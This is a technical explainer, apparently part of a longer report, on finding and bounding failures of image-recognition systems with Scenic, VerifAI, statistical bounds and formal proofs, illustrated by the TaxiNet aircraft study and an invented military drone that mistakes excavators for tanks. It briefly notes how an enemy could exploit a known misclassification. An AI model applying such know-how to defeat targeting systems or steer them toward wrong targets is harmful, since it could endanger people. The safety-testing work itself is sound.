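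In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) gave GPT-4o mini the text and sketches of American crash reports. The model fills in a structured form covering the weather, road, vehicles and broken traffic rules, and a fixed template turns the form into a Scenic program. Judged against forms that people had filled in, the model was right on all the weather and road entries, 98% of the vehicles' movements and 97% of the broken rules. The resulting programs consistently reproduced the intended violations across 2,000 variations.

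The template avoids many programming errors, but it also limits which scenes can be produced. It translates "daytime" as 12:00 and "nighttime" as 22:00, so it never produces a scene at dusk. If a drone's recogniser mistook an excavator for a tank only at dusk, a test built this way would miss the error, however many reports it was based on.

Letting a model write the whole program is more flexible but less reliable. In *David vs. Goliath*, Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) collected 146 pairs of English descriptions and Scenic programs and compared 13 models on 30 test cases. Eleven researchers judged the output of five models and rated GPT-4o highest. Qwen2.5Coder 14B, which users can run on their own hardware, reached about 88% of GPT-4o's score. Running the model locally would matter to an army that can't send descriptions of its targets to a company's servers.

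They also list success rates from earlier systems, which used different test cases and definitions of success.

| Method | Measure of success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request to a model | Program compiles | 9% |
| Request with examples and step-by-step reasoning | Program compiles | 90% |
| Small model trained further on the task | Program compiles | 99.9% |
| The same small model | Compiled program produces a valid simulation | 58.7% |
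| Programs written from videos | Scene generation succeeds | 64% |
| Programs written from text, speech or sketches | Program runs | 89% |

The small model's programs almost always compiled, but about four in ten of the compiled programs failed to produce a valid simulation. A program with correct syntax can still place a car where the map has no room for one. These systems date from 2025 or earlier, and current models probably do better.

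A program that runs may still describe the wrong scenes. A model given "20 to 60 degrees below the horizon" could plausibly write `Range(-60, -20)` for the tilt of `sightline`. The program would compile, but it would put the drone underground, looking up at the excavator through the road. None of its requirements would reject such a scene, because `hiddenShare` accounts only for the tree. An engineer would notice this mistake in the first few images. A mistake that left out every scene after 18:00 would be much harder to spot, because each image would look normal.

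## Searching the scenes for failures with VerifAI

Even a correct scenario program describes far more scenes than anyone can render. Six parameters with ten values each give a million combinations, and a decent recogniser will classify the excavator correctly in most of them. VerifAI, an open-source toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, picks the scenes to run and can use earlier results to choose later ones. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents the toolkit as a way to test systems whose image-recognition part has no formal specification of its own.

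### The loop and its score

VerifAI needs a system to test, a description of its surroundings (such as a Scenic program) and a requirement. It then repeats four steps:

1. A sampler chooses values for the scene parameters.
2. The simulator builds the scene, runs the system in it and returns a record of what happened.
3. A monitor checks the record against the requirement and computes a score.
4. VerifAI stores the parameters and the score in a table and passes the score back to the sampler.

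VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box. It sends the simulator a list of values and gets a record back, so an engineer can connect almost any simulator and doesn't need to analyse the inside of the neural network.

The score is a robustness value, written $\rho$, which is positive when a run meets the requirement and negative when it breaks it. Suppose a car must stay more than 5 metres from an obstacle. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, the requirement is $\square(d>5)$, where $d$ is the distance and $\square$ means "at every moment". Seshia, Torfah and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, turn such a formula into a score by taking the smallest margin during the run:

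$$\rho=\min_t\,\big(d(t)-5\big)$$

If the car never gets closer than 20 metres, the run scores 15. A closest approach of 5.5 metres scores 0.5, and one of 4 metres scores −1. The first two runs would both pass a pass-or-fail test, but the score shows that the second nearly failed, so similar scenes are worth trying.

In one of Dreossi and colleagues' demonstrations, a simulated self-driving car had to steer around a broken-down car and some traffic cones. The search varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the self-driving car's speed and reaction time. The search found that the network failed to detect the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the self-driving car changed lanes too late and crashed.

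### Choosing the next scene

Random sampling draws each scene independently from the program's distribution, without using the scores. Most of the scenes it draws are easy, but the share of runs that fail can be used to estimate the failure rate.

Halton sampling also ignores the scores, but it spreads the scenes evenly. For one parameter, it takes the middle of the range, then the quarter points, then the eighths, and so on. For an hour between 6 and 20, the first seven values are 13:00, 9:30, 16:30, 7:45, 14:45, 11:15 and 18:15. Seven random hours would all miss the period after 18:00 about a third of the time. Other parameters use thirds, fifths and so on, so that their values don't rise and fall together. Scenic uses this sampler by default for parameters that it leaves to VerifAI. With many parameters, the scenes are spread thinly. A thousand scenes in six dimensions are only about as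 dense as a grid with three values per parameter.

Cross-entropy sampling uses the scores from earlier runs to choose new scenes. VerifAI's version divides each parameter's range into buckets. The buckets are equally likely at first, and the sampler raises the probability of those that produce low scores. After a few hundred runs, most of the new scenes resemble earlier failures. This helps collect many examples of a known problem, but the sampler can settle on one kind of failure and miss the others. It also adjusts each parameter separately. If a recogniser fails at dawn when the camera faces east and at dusk when it faces west, the sampler will make all four of these values likely and waste about half its runs on the harmless combinations.

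Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far. For each untried scene, the model predicts a score and estimates how uncertain that prediction is, and the sampler picks a scene where the score is probably low or the uncertainty is large. The extra calculation is worthwhile when each run is slow, there are only a few parameters, and the score changes smoothly with them. Bayesian optimisation is a poor choice for a search that renders a hundred thousand still images, because fitting the model can take longer than rendering them.

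VerifAI's *Search Techniques* page also lists simulated annealing, a random walk through the scenes that accepts fewer steps in the wrong direction as it goes on. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, added a multi-armed bandit sampler, named after the problem of choosing between slot machines. For each bucket $j$ of a parameter, it computes

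$$Q_j=f_j+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_j}}$$

where $t$ counts all runs so far, $n_j$ counts those from the bucket, and $f_j$ is the share of those that failed. The next scene comes from the bucket with the highest $Q_j$. After 100 runs, a bucket with 10 failures in 50 runs has a value of 0.63, and one with no failures in 4 runs has 1.52. The sampler therefore returns to the bucket that it has barely tried.

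Viswanadha and colleagues compared three samplers on seven driving scenarios, giving each 30 minutes per scenario. Cross-entropy found the most near-collisions, the bandit slightly fewer, and Halton fewer still. The bandit found more varied failures than cross-entropy did. Running five simulations at once allowed 2.7 to 5 times as many runs, which may help more than a better sampler.

| Sampler | Uses scores | When to prefer it |
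|---|---|---|
| Random | No | The tester also wants a failure rate |
| Halton | No | A first look at a few parameters, or an even sweep of one |
| Cross-entropy | Yes | The tester wants many examples of a failure that the search has started to find |
| Bayesian optimisation | Yes | Each run is slow and there are few parameters |
| Multi-armed bandit | Yes | The tester wants many failures of different kinds |

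### The aircraft that lost the centreline

The fullest published example of the whole procedure concerns TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing. A hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing didn't tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they couldn't guess in advance where the network was likely to fail.

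Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. If $e$ is the distance from the centreline in metres, the formula is

$$\varphi_{\text{always}}=\square\,(|e|\le1.5)$$

To get more varied tests, Fremont and colleagues also let the aircraft start up to 8 metres to either side. It then had to come within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run:

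$$\varphi_{\text{eventually}}=\lozenge_{[0,10]}\,\square\,(|e|\le1.5)$$

The symbol $\lozenge_{[0,10]}$ means "at some moment in the first 10 seconds". For the first formula, $\rho$ is the smallest value of $1.5-|e|$ during the run. For the second, $\rho$ is the smallest value from the tenth second onwards, because that is the latest the aircraft may start to comply. An aircraft that starts 6 metres off, gets within 1.2 metres by the eighth second and stays there scores −4.5 on the first formula and at least 0.3 on the second.

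The search covered six parameters: the starting position along and across the runway, the heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain, and the time of day. A Scenic program drew the time uniformly between 6:00 and 18:00, the starting position from the first 2,000 metres of the runway, and a heading of up to 30 degrees off the centreline. Two thirds of the scenes were dry. In the others, rain was between 25% and 100%, and the program allowed only clouds that can produce rain.

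Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them. In about 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met the second requirement only 55% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of the runs.

To find out why, Fremont and colleagues plotted the scores in the table against each parameter. TaxiNet did well in the late morning and consistently badly in the early morning, which they attributed to dim light. Its scores also fell to about −30 when the aircraft started 1,350 to 1,500 metres along the runway, meaning the aircraft ended up more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map shows that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 metres, and the centreline and edge markings are hard to see in images from there.

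At 8:00, TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 14:00 it did worse under the clear sky. Bright light couldn't explain the afternoon result, since the network did very well at noon. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make this shadow much fainter.

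They tested this explanation with a new program that kept the sky clear and the aircraft's starting position fixed and varied only the time, using Halton sampling. With shadows on, the scores fluctuated strongly through the afternoon. When they turned shadows off, the fluctuations disappeared. The plots alone could not isolate the effect of shadows, because the time of day also changes the brightness and colour of the light.

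To check whether the controller was at fault, Fremont and colleagues reran the failures using the simulator's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the network's estimates had caused the failures.

Finally, they retrained the network on new images from the same scenario program, keeping the size of the training set the same.

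| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| More scenes at the runway's start and near the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

After the first retraining, performance no longer depended on clouds or time of day, but the intersection remained a problem. For the last version, the researchers took half of the images from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, up from a fifth. The aircraft then rarely left the runway there, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. On the rest of the runway, this version did worse than the previous two. Cross-entropy sampling could have identified the intersection without a person's help. When run on the network trained on random scenes, it assigned a probability of 79% to the stretch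 between 1,400 and 1,600 metres after about 1,200 runs.

Part of the improvement may have come from training on scenes with the same distribution as the test. Concentrating on failures can also make the network worse. An appendix to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes further training of the 82% network with 20% more images. The result rose to 85% when the extra images were ordinary random scenes, but fell to 73% when they all came from around the intersection. Even the best version, at 86%, failed one run in seven, which Fremont and colleagues call clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

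### Narrowing a program to its failures

A person can find patterns across six parameters by looking at plots. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging* (Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2019) automates the search for patterns for squeezeDet, the car detector from the 2018 Scenic experiments. The method outputs a new Scenic program that generates mostly scenes on which the detector fails.

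They started with four programs for awkward traffic situations, such as a car sticking out over a striped traffic island. From each program they rendered 950 images for finding patterns and another 950 for checking them. They labelled an image "correct" if the detector's F1 score on it, $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$, was above 0.8. They put each label in a table with the scene parameters that had produced the image and some derived quantities, such as the distance between the cars.

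Two standard methods extracted rules from the table. A decision tree splits the scenes repeatedly, each time at the value that best separates successes from failures. The other method, called anchors, starts from a single scene and looks for a few conditions that almost guarantee the same outcome. In the traffic-island program, the best rule for failures was that the other car was within 8.84 metres, was a model called the Pranger, and had an x-coordinate below a certain value. Kim and colleagues added these conditions to the program and rendered 500 new images from the narrower version.

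| Situation | Failures with the original program | Failures with the narrowed program |
|---|---|---|
| Car over a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car hiding another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merging in sun glare | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| Car cutting in abruptly | 10.4% | 57.3% |

The new images are good evidence that the rules describe real patterns, because neither rule-finding method had used them. However, on the 950 check images, rules for failure missed most of the failures, and some caught none. A rule may also describe something that is only correlated with the cause. "Pranger" could matter because of the vehicle's shape, size or markings, and telling which would take a further experiment.

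A rule can't include a cause that isn't in the table. In the junction scenes, Grand Theft Auto V sometimes placed pedestrians who weren't in the Scenic program near the camera, and the detector often reported them as cars. The researchers had no data from the game on these pedestrians and suspect that this is why one of their methods did poorly on these scenes.

The F1 label would not suit the drone, because it can miss the one error that the search is meant to find. If an image contains three tanks and an excavator, and the recogniser reports all four as tanks, precision is 3/4 and recall is 1. The F1 score is then 0.86, so the image counts as correct.

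### A search for the excavator error

The drone needs a score that depends only on false tank reports, which the specification forbids at a confidence of 0.5 or more. If $c(s)$ is the highest tank confidence in the image of scene $s$, a suitable score is

$$\rho(s)=0.5-c(s)$$

For the rule that the drone acts only after 20 tank reports in a row, the score has to cover a video. A stretch of 20 frames breaks the requirement only if every frame contains a false report, so the frame with the lowest tank confidence decides the score of that stretch, and the worst stretch decides the score of the video:

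$$\rho=\min_k\ \max_{k\le i\le k+19}\,(0.5-c_i)$$

The engineer must read the confidences before the recogniser discards the low ones. If the recogniser's software deletes every box with a confidence below 0.5, then $c$ is 0 in every scene that passes. Those scenes all score 0.5, so no sampler can use the scores to identify which of them came close to failing.

The choice of parameters also matters. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested five recent detectors on stop signs, mainly in simulation. The detectors did worst in dim conditions, such as fog and a low sun, and also struggled when the sign was partly hidden or far away. The excavator program already varies the hour, the distance and the tree, but the engineer should add fog.

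To keep the example short, suppose the search varies only the hour, the distance and the angle of the excavator's arm (all the results below are invented). The hour is divided into 7 buckets of two hours, the distance into 4 of 300 metres, and the angle into 6 of 15 degrees, which makes $7\times4\times6=168$ combinations. The recogniser fails on 85% of the scenes in one combination and on none elsewhere. In that combination, the hour is between 18:00 and 20:00, the distance is between 900 and 1,200 metres, and the arm is roughly level, between −10 and 5 degrees.

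The engineer first runs 200 random scenes and finds no failure. Some of the scores are low, though:

| Hour | Distance | Arm angle | Tank confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | 700 m | 35° | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 17:50 | 820 m | 12° | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 18:40 | 1,240 m | 4° | 0.44 | 0.06 |

A simple version of cross-entropy sampling now takes the 20 scenes with the lowest scores and counts how many fall in each bucket. Ten are from 18:00 or later, eight are between 900 and 1,200 metres, and ten have a roughly level arm. These shares become the new probabilities, so the chance of drawing the weak combination rises from 1/168 to $0.5\times0.4\times0.5=1/10$. The next 200 scenes include 20 from that combination, and the recogniser fails on 17 of them. In one of these failures, it reports an excavator at 19:10 and 900 metres, with its arm level, as a tank with confidence 0.83, which gives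 a score of −0.33.

The recogniser failed on 8.5% of the scenes in the search's second batch, which overstates its failure rate. On scenes drawn from the original program, the rate is $0.85/168$, or about 0.5%.

All 17 failures happened at dusk with a level arm. As with TaxiNet, the time of day changes several things at once, so the engineer takes the 19:10 scene and changes one thing at a time.

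| Change to the scene | Tank confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.83 |
| Tree removed | 0.82 |
| Shadows switched off | 0.80 |
| Light raised to midday level, sun not moved | 0.33 |
| Arm raised to 40° | 0.21 |

The tree and the shadows hardly matter. The error occurs only with both dim light and a level arm, since changing either one removes it. Perhaps the bucket fades into the dark ground, so the arm looks like a gun barrel. The engineer can test this by painting the bucket white in the simulator and changing nothing else. If the confidence stays at 0.83, the explanation is wrong. The engineer should also repeat the changes on the other 16 failures, because a single scene may be unusual.

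The obvious remedy is to add dusk scenes with level arms to the training images. The TaxiNet result of 73% is a reason to mix in many ordinary scenes too. The retrained recogniser may now miss tanks at dusk, so it needs a second search over scenes with real tanks, using the score $c(s)-0.5$.

### When the search finds nothing

Suppose the engineer had stopped after the first 200 scenes. The report would have read "200 scenes, no failures", although the recogniser fails on most scenes in one combination. With a failure rate of 0.5%, this happens in about 36% of such tests:

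$$\left(1-\frac{0.85}{168}\right)^{200}\approx0.36$$

Finding a rarer failure would take many more scenes. Random sampling at least lets us calculate how rare the remaining failures must be, which the next section does.

The same calculation doesn't work for a search that uses scores, because its scenes depend on each other. Early results can also steer the search wrongly. If none of the 20 lowest scores had come from scenes before 8:00, the simple version above would have given those hours a probability of zero and never rendered another dawn scene. A better version keeps a small probability for every bucket, but it still rarely samples the unpromising ones.

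Viswanadha and colleagues describe a search that missed failures that existed. In their scenario, a car approached a junction along with five others and had to keep 5 metres away from each. When they combined the five requirements into one score that counted only a violation of all five as a failure, cross-entropy sampling found no counterexample. The bandit sampler, which worked through the requirements separately in order of priority, found scenes that violated all five when it ran simulations in parallel. An engineer who had used only the first method might have concluded that no such scenes existed.

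A search that finds no failures is therefore informative only if the reader knows the score, the sampler and the number of runs. It doesn't cover scenes that the program leaves out, such as those with covered excavators.

### Published military use

No published study appears to have used Scenic or VerifAI to test military target recognition. VerifAI's list of case studies contains one on aircraft taxiing and one on driving. Scenic's list of publications is longer but doesn't include any on military targets either. The 2026 work by Chang and colleagues and by Ito and Azumi is also about driving. Someone may have run such a test in a classified project or inside a contractor, where the results wouldn't be public.

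DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, partly funded VerifAI, and Boeing developed TaxiNet for a DARPA programme on assuring the safety of learning systems. Military researchers use simulated images mostly to train recognisers. Heslinga, van de Sande and colleagues (2024), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, reviewed methods for training military AI on simulated data. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) comes closer to the excavator problem. It describes a method for finding which image features affect a detector's decisions and changing the synthetic training images accordingly, and it reports tests on infrared images of vehicles from a US defence dataset. The method repairs weaknesses in a detector but doesn't search a scenario program for counterexamples.

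The loop, the table and the experiments that change one thing at a time should all carry over to the drone, since none of them depends on what the camera is looking at. The search may not work as well. TaxiNet's score is a distance in metres, which changes gradually as the aircraft drifts. A recogniser's confidence can jump between two nearly identical images, and a score that jumps does little to guide a sampler.

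The failures in the published cases were also fairly common. TaxiNet failed 45% of its runs. *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Seshia, 2021) summarises a driving study in which a self-driving car turned right while a pedestrian was crossing. The car broke the safety requirement in 2% of 1,294 simulations, and the failures were traced to software that kept losing track of the pedestrian. A recogniser that an army would consider using should fail much less often, and these studies don't show how well the samplers find failures that occur once in a hundred thousand scenes.

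Military targets also differ from runways and pedestrians because an enemy may try to fool the camera. An enemy who knows that the recogniser confuses excavators with tanks at dusk can send excavators out at dusk to draw fire, or disguise tanks as excavators. The worst scene matters more than the average one against such an opponent, which is a good reason to search for failures as well as measure their rate.

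## From simulated scenes to failure bounds and proofs

The 200 random excavator scenes without a failure were weak evidence, but an engineer can calculate how weak. If the recogniser failed on 3% of the program's scenes, 200 independent scenes would all pass with a probability of only 0.2%. At a failure rate of 1.5%, that probability is about 5%. An engineer who accepts a 5% risk of being wrong can therefore claim that the rate is below 1.5%. (In the invented example it was 0.5%.)

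### From counts to an upper bound

The Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934, extends this calculation to tests that contain failures. Suppose the recogniser fails on $k$ of $n$ independent scenes. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate $p_U$ at which a test would produce $k$ or fewer failures with a probability of exactly 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.05$$

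With no failures, this simplifies to $p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is roughly $3/n$. So 3,000 excavator scenes without a failure give a bound of 0.10%. If the recogniser fails on four of the 3,000, the estimated rate is 0.13% and the bound is 0.305%. To show that failures are rarer than one in 100,000, the engineer would need about 300,000 scenes without a failure.

The 95% describes the method, not the individual result. If many engineers tested recognisers this way, at least 95% would get a bound above the true rate.

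The calculation also requires independent scenes. The 3,000 frames that a drone records while circling one excavator for 100 seconds count as little more than one scene. The engineer has to choose the number of scenes in advance, because someone who stops as soon as the bound looks good will often stop after a lucky streak. If the developers retrain the recogniser on the four failures, they need 3,000 new scenes, because a perfect score on the old ones might only mean that the recogniser has learned those scenes.

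### When the drone flies somewhere else

The bound applies to the distribution the scenes came from. The operational distribution, or how often each kind of scene will occur where the drone is used, may be quite different. Suppose all four failures were among 60 scenes with a low sun and a heavily hidden excavator, and the drone's unit will encounter such scenes far more often than the scenario program produced them (all figures are invented).

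| Kind of scene | Tested | Failures | Failure rate | Share of test | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun, heavily hidden | 60 | 4 | 6.7% | 2% | 30% |
| All others | 2,940 | 0 | 0% | 98% | 70% |

The estimated failure rate in real use is

$$0.3\times6.7\%+0.7\times0\%=2\%$$

This is 15 times the 0.13% from the test, although neither the recogniser nor its results have changed.

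The upper bound rises too. If the engineer computes a 97.5% bound for each row, both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence. The bounds are 16.2% for the difficult scenes and 0.13% for the others, which gives about 5% in real use. Part of this increase comes from having only 60 difficult scenes. With 1,500 scenes of each kind, and failures on 100 of the difficult ones and none of the others, the same calculation would give 2.6%.

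Reweighting works only for recorded differences. If the test contained no covered excavators, there are no results on them to give more weight to.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, handle a new environment by adding a second probability to the guarantee. Their method, developed with funding from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, first tests a vision system in one environment and builds a model of its errors, in which each error rate is a range instead of a single number. From this model they calculate a limit on the chance of an unsafe run. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the error rates there fall within the model's ranges. The result might be a 90% probability that at most 1% of runs are unsafe. The 90% figure falls as the new environment becomes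 less like the original one.

They tried this on a synthetic navigation task and on Mountain Car, a simple benchmark in which a car must build momentum to climb out of a valley. A drone unit could do something similar with footage from its first flights, but only if someone on the ground established what the footage showed.

### Contracts in ScenicProver

Much of a drone's software is ordinary code that tracks vehicles, applies rules and reads other sensors. Engineers can often prove such code correct, which leaves less to test. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool built on Scenic that combines such proofs with simulated tests.

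The engineer splits the system into components and writes a contract for each, stating what the component guarantees whenever a given assumption holds. For example, a laser rangefinder's contract might guarantee that its reading is within 5 metres of the true distance, assuming dry weather. A run in the rain can't break this contract, because the assumption doesn't hold.

ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract. The engineer can run simulations, and the tool then calculates a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the share of runs that satisfy the contract. The engineer can also supply a proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies every step of a mathematical argument. A valid proof counts as 100%. Or the engineer can assume that the contract holds with a stated probability and confidence, for instance because the manufacturer guarantees it.

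To combine two contracts, suppose the recogniser satisfies its contract in at least a share $p_1$ of runs and the tracking software satisfies its own in at least $p_2$. The recogniser then fails in at most $1-p_1$ of runs and the tracking software in at most $1-p_2$. In the worst case they never fail in the same run, so the shares add up, and both contracts hold in at least

$$1-(1-p_1)-(1-p_2)=p_1+p_2-1$$

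With bounds of 99.7% for the recogniser and 99.9% for the tracking software, the combined bound is 99.6%, however the failures are related. The evidence for the two bounds must be independent, though, because ScenicProver multiplies their confidences, so two bounds with 99.9% confidence give one with 99.8%. The combined bound also falls as the chain gets longer, and ten components at 99% each guarantee only 90% for the whole.

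Vin and colleagues tried the tool on two simulated systems, with eight hours of simulation for each method.

| System | Scenes covered by proof | Lower bound from tests of the whole system | Lower bound with contracts and proofs | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone beside a wall | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

The braking system has to keep a car more than 5 metres behind the one in front. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar is assumed to be accurate to 0.1 metres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser if there is no rain or snow. When both are accurate, the median is too, whatever the camera reports, because the middle one of three numbers can't lie outside a range that contains two of them. A Lean proof based on this argument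 covered 35% of the scenes, so Vin and colleagues could run all their simulations on the other 65%. They got a better bound this way in 15 minutes than from eight hours of testing the whole system.

The 91.55% comes from applying the rule for combining bounds to two figures. Tests gave 92.55% for the distance measurement, and Vin and colleagues assumed 99% for the brakes.

The failure counts give reason to doubt part of the improvement. When Vin and colleagues tested the whole system, the distance measurement failed in 220 of 3,594 valid runs (6.1%). With contracts, it failed in 197 of 5,519 (3.6%), counting every run that the proof covered as a pass. Both sets of runs came from the same Scenic program, so the two rates should be close, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The simulated radar and laser may sometimes be less accurate than the proof assumes. If so, the proof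 would still be valid, but some of the runs it covers would have failed in the simulator.

The drone in the other study flies along a wall in wind and must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor. It never failed, and the 99.61% is the Clopper-Pearson bound for its 1,752 runs. With contracts, Vin and colleagues simulated 1,738 runs and counted another 1,980 scenes as passes because the proof covered them, giving 3,718 passes and a bound of 99.81%. They wrote the proofs for the braking system by hand, which took a long time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes, and Lean checks them the same way it checks handwritten ones.

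Neither study contains an image recogniser. The simulated camera in the braking system outputs the true distance plus random noise, and the drone's position sensors work similarly. In the excavator example, contracts would reduce the number of scenes that need rendering. Suppose the drone's software discards every tank report that its rangefinder places beyond 1,200 metres, and the rangefinder is accurate to within 5 metres in dry weather. In a dry scene with an excavator more than 1,205 metres away, the software will discard any false tank report, so the engineer can count the scene as a pass without rendering it. The results for the remaining scenes still depend on the renderer. Vin and colleagues note that their test results are sound for the simulated system and leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

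### Reusing short simulations

Testing the rule that the drone acts only after 20 tank reports in a row requires simulating whole flights, which takes much longer than simulating single images. Statistical model checking estimates from many simulated runs how often a system meets such a requirement. In October 2026, a Berkeley group published *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026), which shows how to do this with shorter runs by simulating the parts of a long scenario separately and calculating the result for the whole.

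Their examples are drives made up of straight roads, curves, intersections and roundabouts. To estimate how a car does on a straight road followed by an intersection, they simulate each part many times. The difficulty is that the cars in the intersection runs start at speeds the engineer chose, while cars that have just driven down the straight road arrive at other speeds. The method therefore gives each intersection run a weight,

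$$w=\frac{\text{how often cars leave the straight road in this state}}{\text{how often the intersection runs start in this state}}$$

If 10% of the intersection runs start at about 12 metres per second, but 30% of cars leave the straight road at that speed, each of those runs counts three times.

Some requirements, such as a ban on driving slowly for more than three steps in a row, depend on what happened in an earlier part. The method handles them by carrying a count from one part to the next. For the drone, this could be the number of consecutive tank reports.

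Pomalapally and colleagues compared their estimates with direct simulation for 28 combinations of scenario and requirement. The estimates differed by at most about 8 percentage points, except for one that was off by 11.6 because the states in which cars left one part didn't overlap enough with the states in which runs of the next part began. In 15 minutes, the method produced 14.6 times as many runs as direct simulation, and its average error against the reference results was 2.9 percentage points instead of 3.9. When both methods had the same total computing time, they were about equally accurate, so the benefit comes from running the parts in parallel and using the same runs for several scenarios.

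An error of 3 percentage points is far too large to show that fewer than 0.1% of flights end in a false alarm. The method is better suited to early development, when engineers need to distinguish a 20% failure rate from a 40% one. It also assumes that the controller reacts only to the current state, so it wouldn't cover a recogniser that remembers earlier frames unless the state included that memory.

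### Proving one tile at a time

A proof covers every scene in a range, so it doesn't depend on how often each one occurs. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, describe what they call the first proof that a network's output is correct, within a tolerance, for every input of interest. Their network looks at an image of a road and estimates how far the camera is from the centre line and at what angle it points. The method, Tiler, has five steps:

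1. Divide the range of scene parameters into small cells, called tiles.
2. For each tile, write down the lowest and highest correct answer, $l$ and $u$.
3. For each pixel, calculate the darkest and brightest value it can have anywhere in the tile.
4. With a proof tool, find limits $l'$ and $u'$ on the network's output for all images within those pixel limits.
5. Calculate the largest possible error in the tile, $\max(u'-l,\ u-l')$.

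Suppose that in one tile the camera is between 10.0 and 10.1 units from the centre line, and the tool shows that the network's answer is always between 9.7 and 10.6. The error is then at most 0.6 units anywhere in that tile.

The third step was possible because the simulated world is just a flat road with three painted lines under a black sky. A pixel's brightness depends only on how far to the side its line of sight meets the road, so Yang and Rinard could calculate its highest and lowest values by checking a few points of each tile.

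The 960,000 tiles cover 80 units of sideways movement (about 4 metres) and 120 degrees of rotation. Across this range, the network's position error is never more than 12.66 units, or about 63 centimetres, and in 99% of it the error is below 2.65 units. The largest error found by sampling was 9.12 units, so the true maximum is between 9.12 and 12.66. The gap exists partly because the pixel limits also allow images that the camera could never record, such as one with every pixel at its brightest. Smaller tiles make the limits tighter but take longer to check.

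The last step would be simpler for the excavator. Every scene in a tile contains an excavator and no tank, so the engineer would only have to check that the highest possible tank confidence is below 0.5.

### A network in place of the renderer

Yang and Rinard calculated the extreme values of each pixel for three painted lines, but nobody can do this for a modern game engine. Serrano and colleagues instead train a second network, called a decoder, to imitate the simulator by turning scene parameters into an image. The engineer then connects the decoder to the network under test, forming a single network whose inputs are scene parameters. An ordinary proof tool can analyse this combined network, and it only has to search over a few parameters instead of all the pixels.

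In their experiment, a network estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. The decoder learned from 10,000 simulated images, each labelled with the distance and the car's angle to the line. Serrano and colleagues divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells and checked whether the estimate in each cell was always within 25 centimetres of the true distance. The tool proved this for 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and reached no result for the other 126. Each counterexample consists of a distance and an angle, so an engineer can see where the network fails without looking at the image.

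Many properties of a scene are hard to list as parameters, such as the ways a painted line can wear away. In another experiment, the decoder learned to use an extra input for the width of a break in the line. The tool then proved only 37% of the cells, even with a tolerance of 50 centimetres.

The decoder doesn't need a simulator. It could also learn from photographs, provided somebody had recorded the distance and angle for each.

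### Every view of a scanned scene

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) works with the renderer itself. It uses scenes called Gaussian splats, which are made of many coloured, partly transparent blobs. A program can learn the blobs from photographs of a real place, and the result often looks realistic. To draw an image, the renderer projects each blob onto the picture, calculates how opaque it is at each pixel, and blends the colours from front to back.

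Li and colleagues replace every number in this process with a lower and an upper limit that hold across a range of camera positions and directions. The resulting limits for each pixel contain its value in every image the camera could record within that range.

Blending causes the most trouble, because the blob in front can change when the camera moves. If a red, a green and a blue blob could each be in front, a simple calculation counts all three at full strength, and the upper limit on the color becomes white. Li and colleagues get tighter limits by working out for each pair of blobs which one can hide the other, instead of sorting them all by depth. They also found that long, thin blobs make the limits much looser, and that training the scene to avoid them helps.

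Their smallest scene, a Lego bulldozer, has 56,989 blobs, and the largest, an airport, has 878,217. The limits are correct but often loose. When the camera at the airport turned by up to 0.001 radians (0.06 degrees), the average gap between the limits was about 59 of 255 brightness levels in each colour. In images they sampled from the same range, the gap was only about 3 levels.

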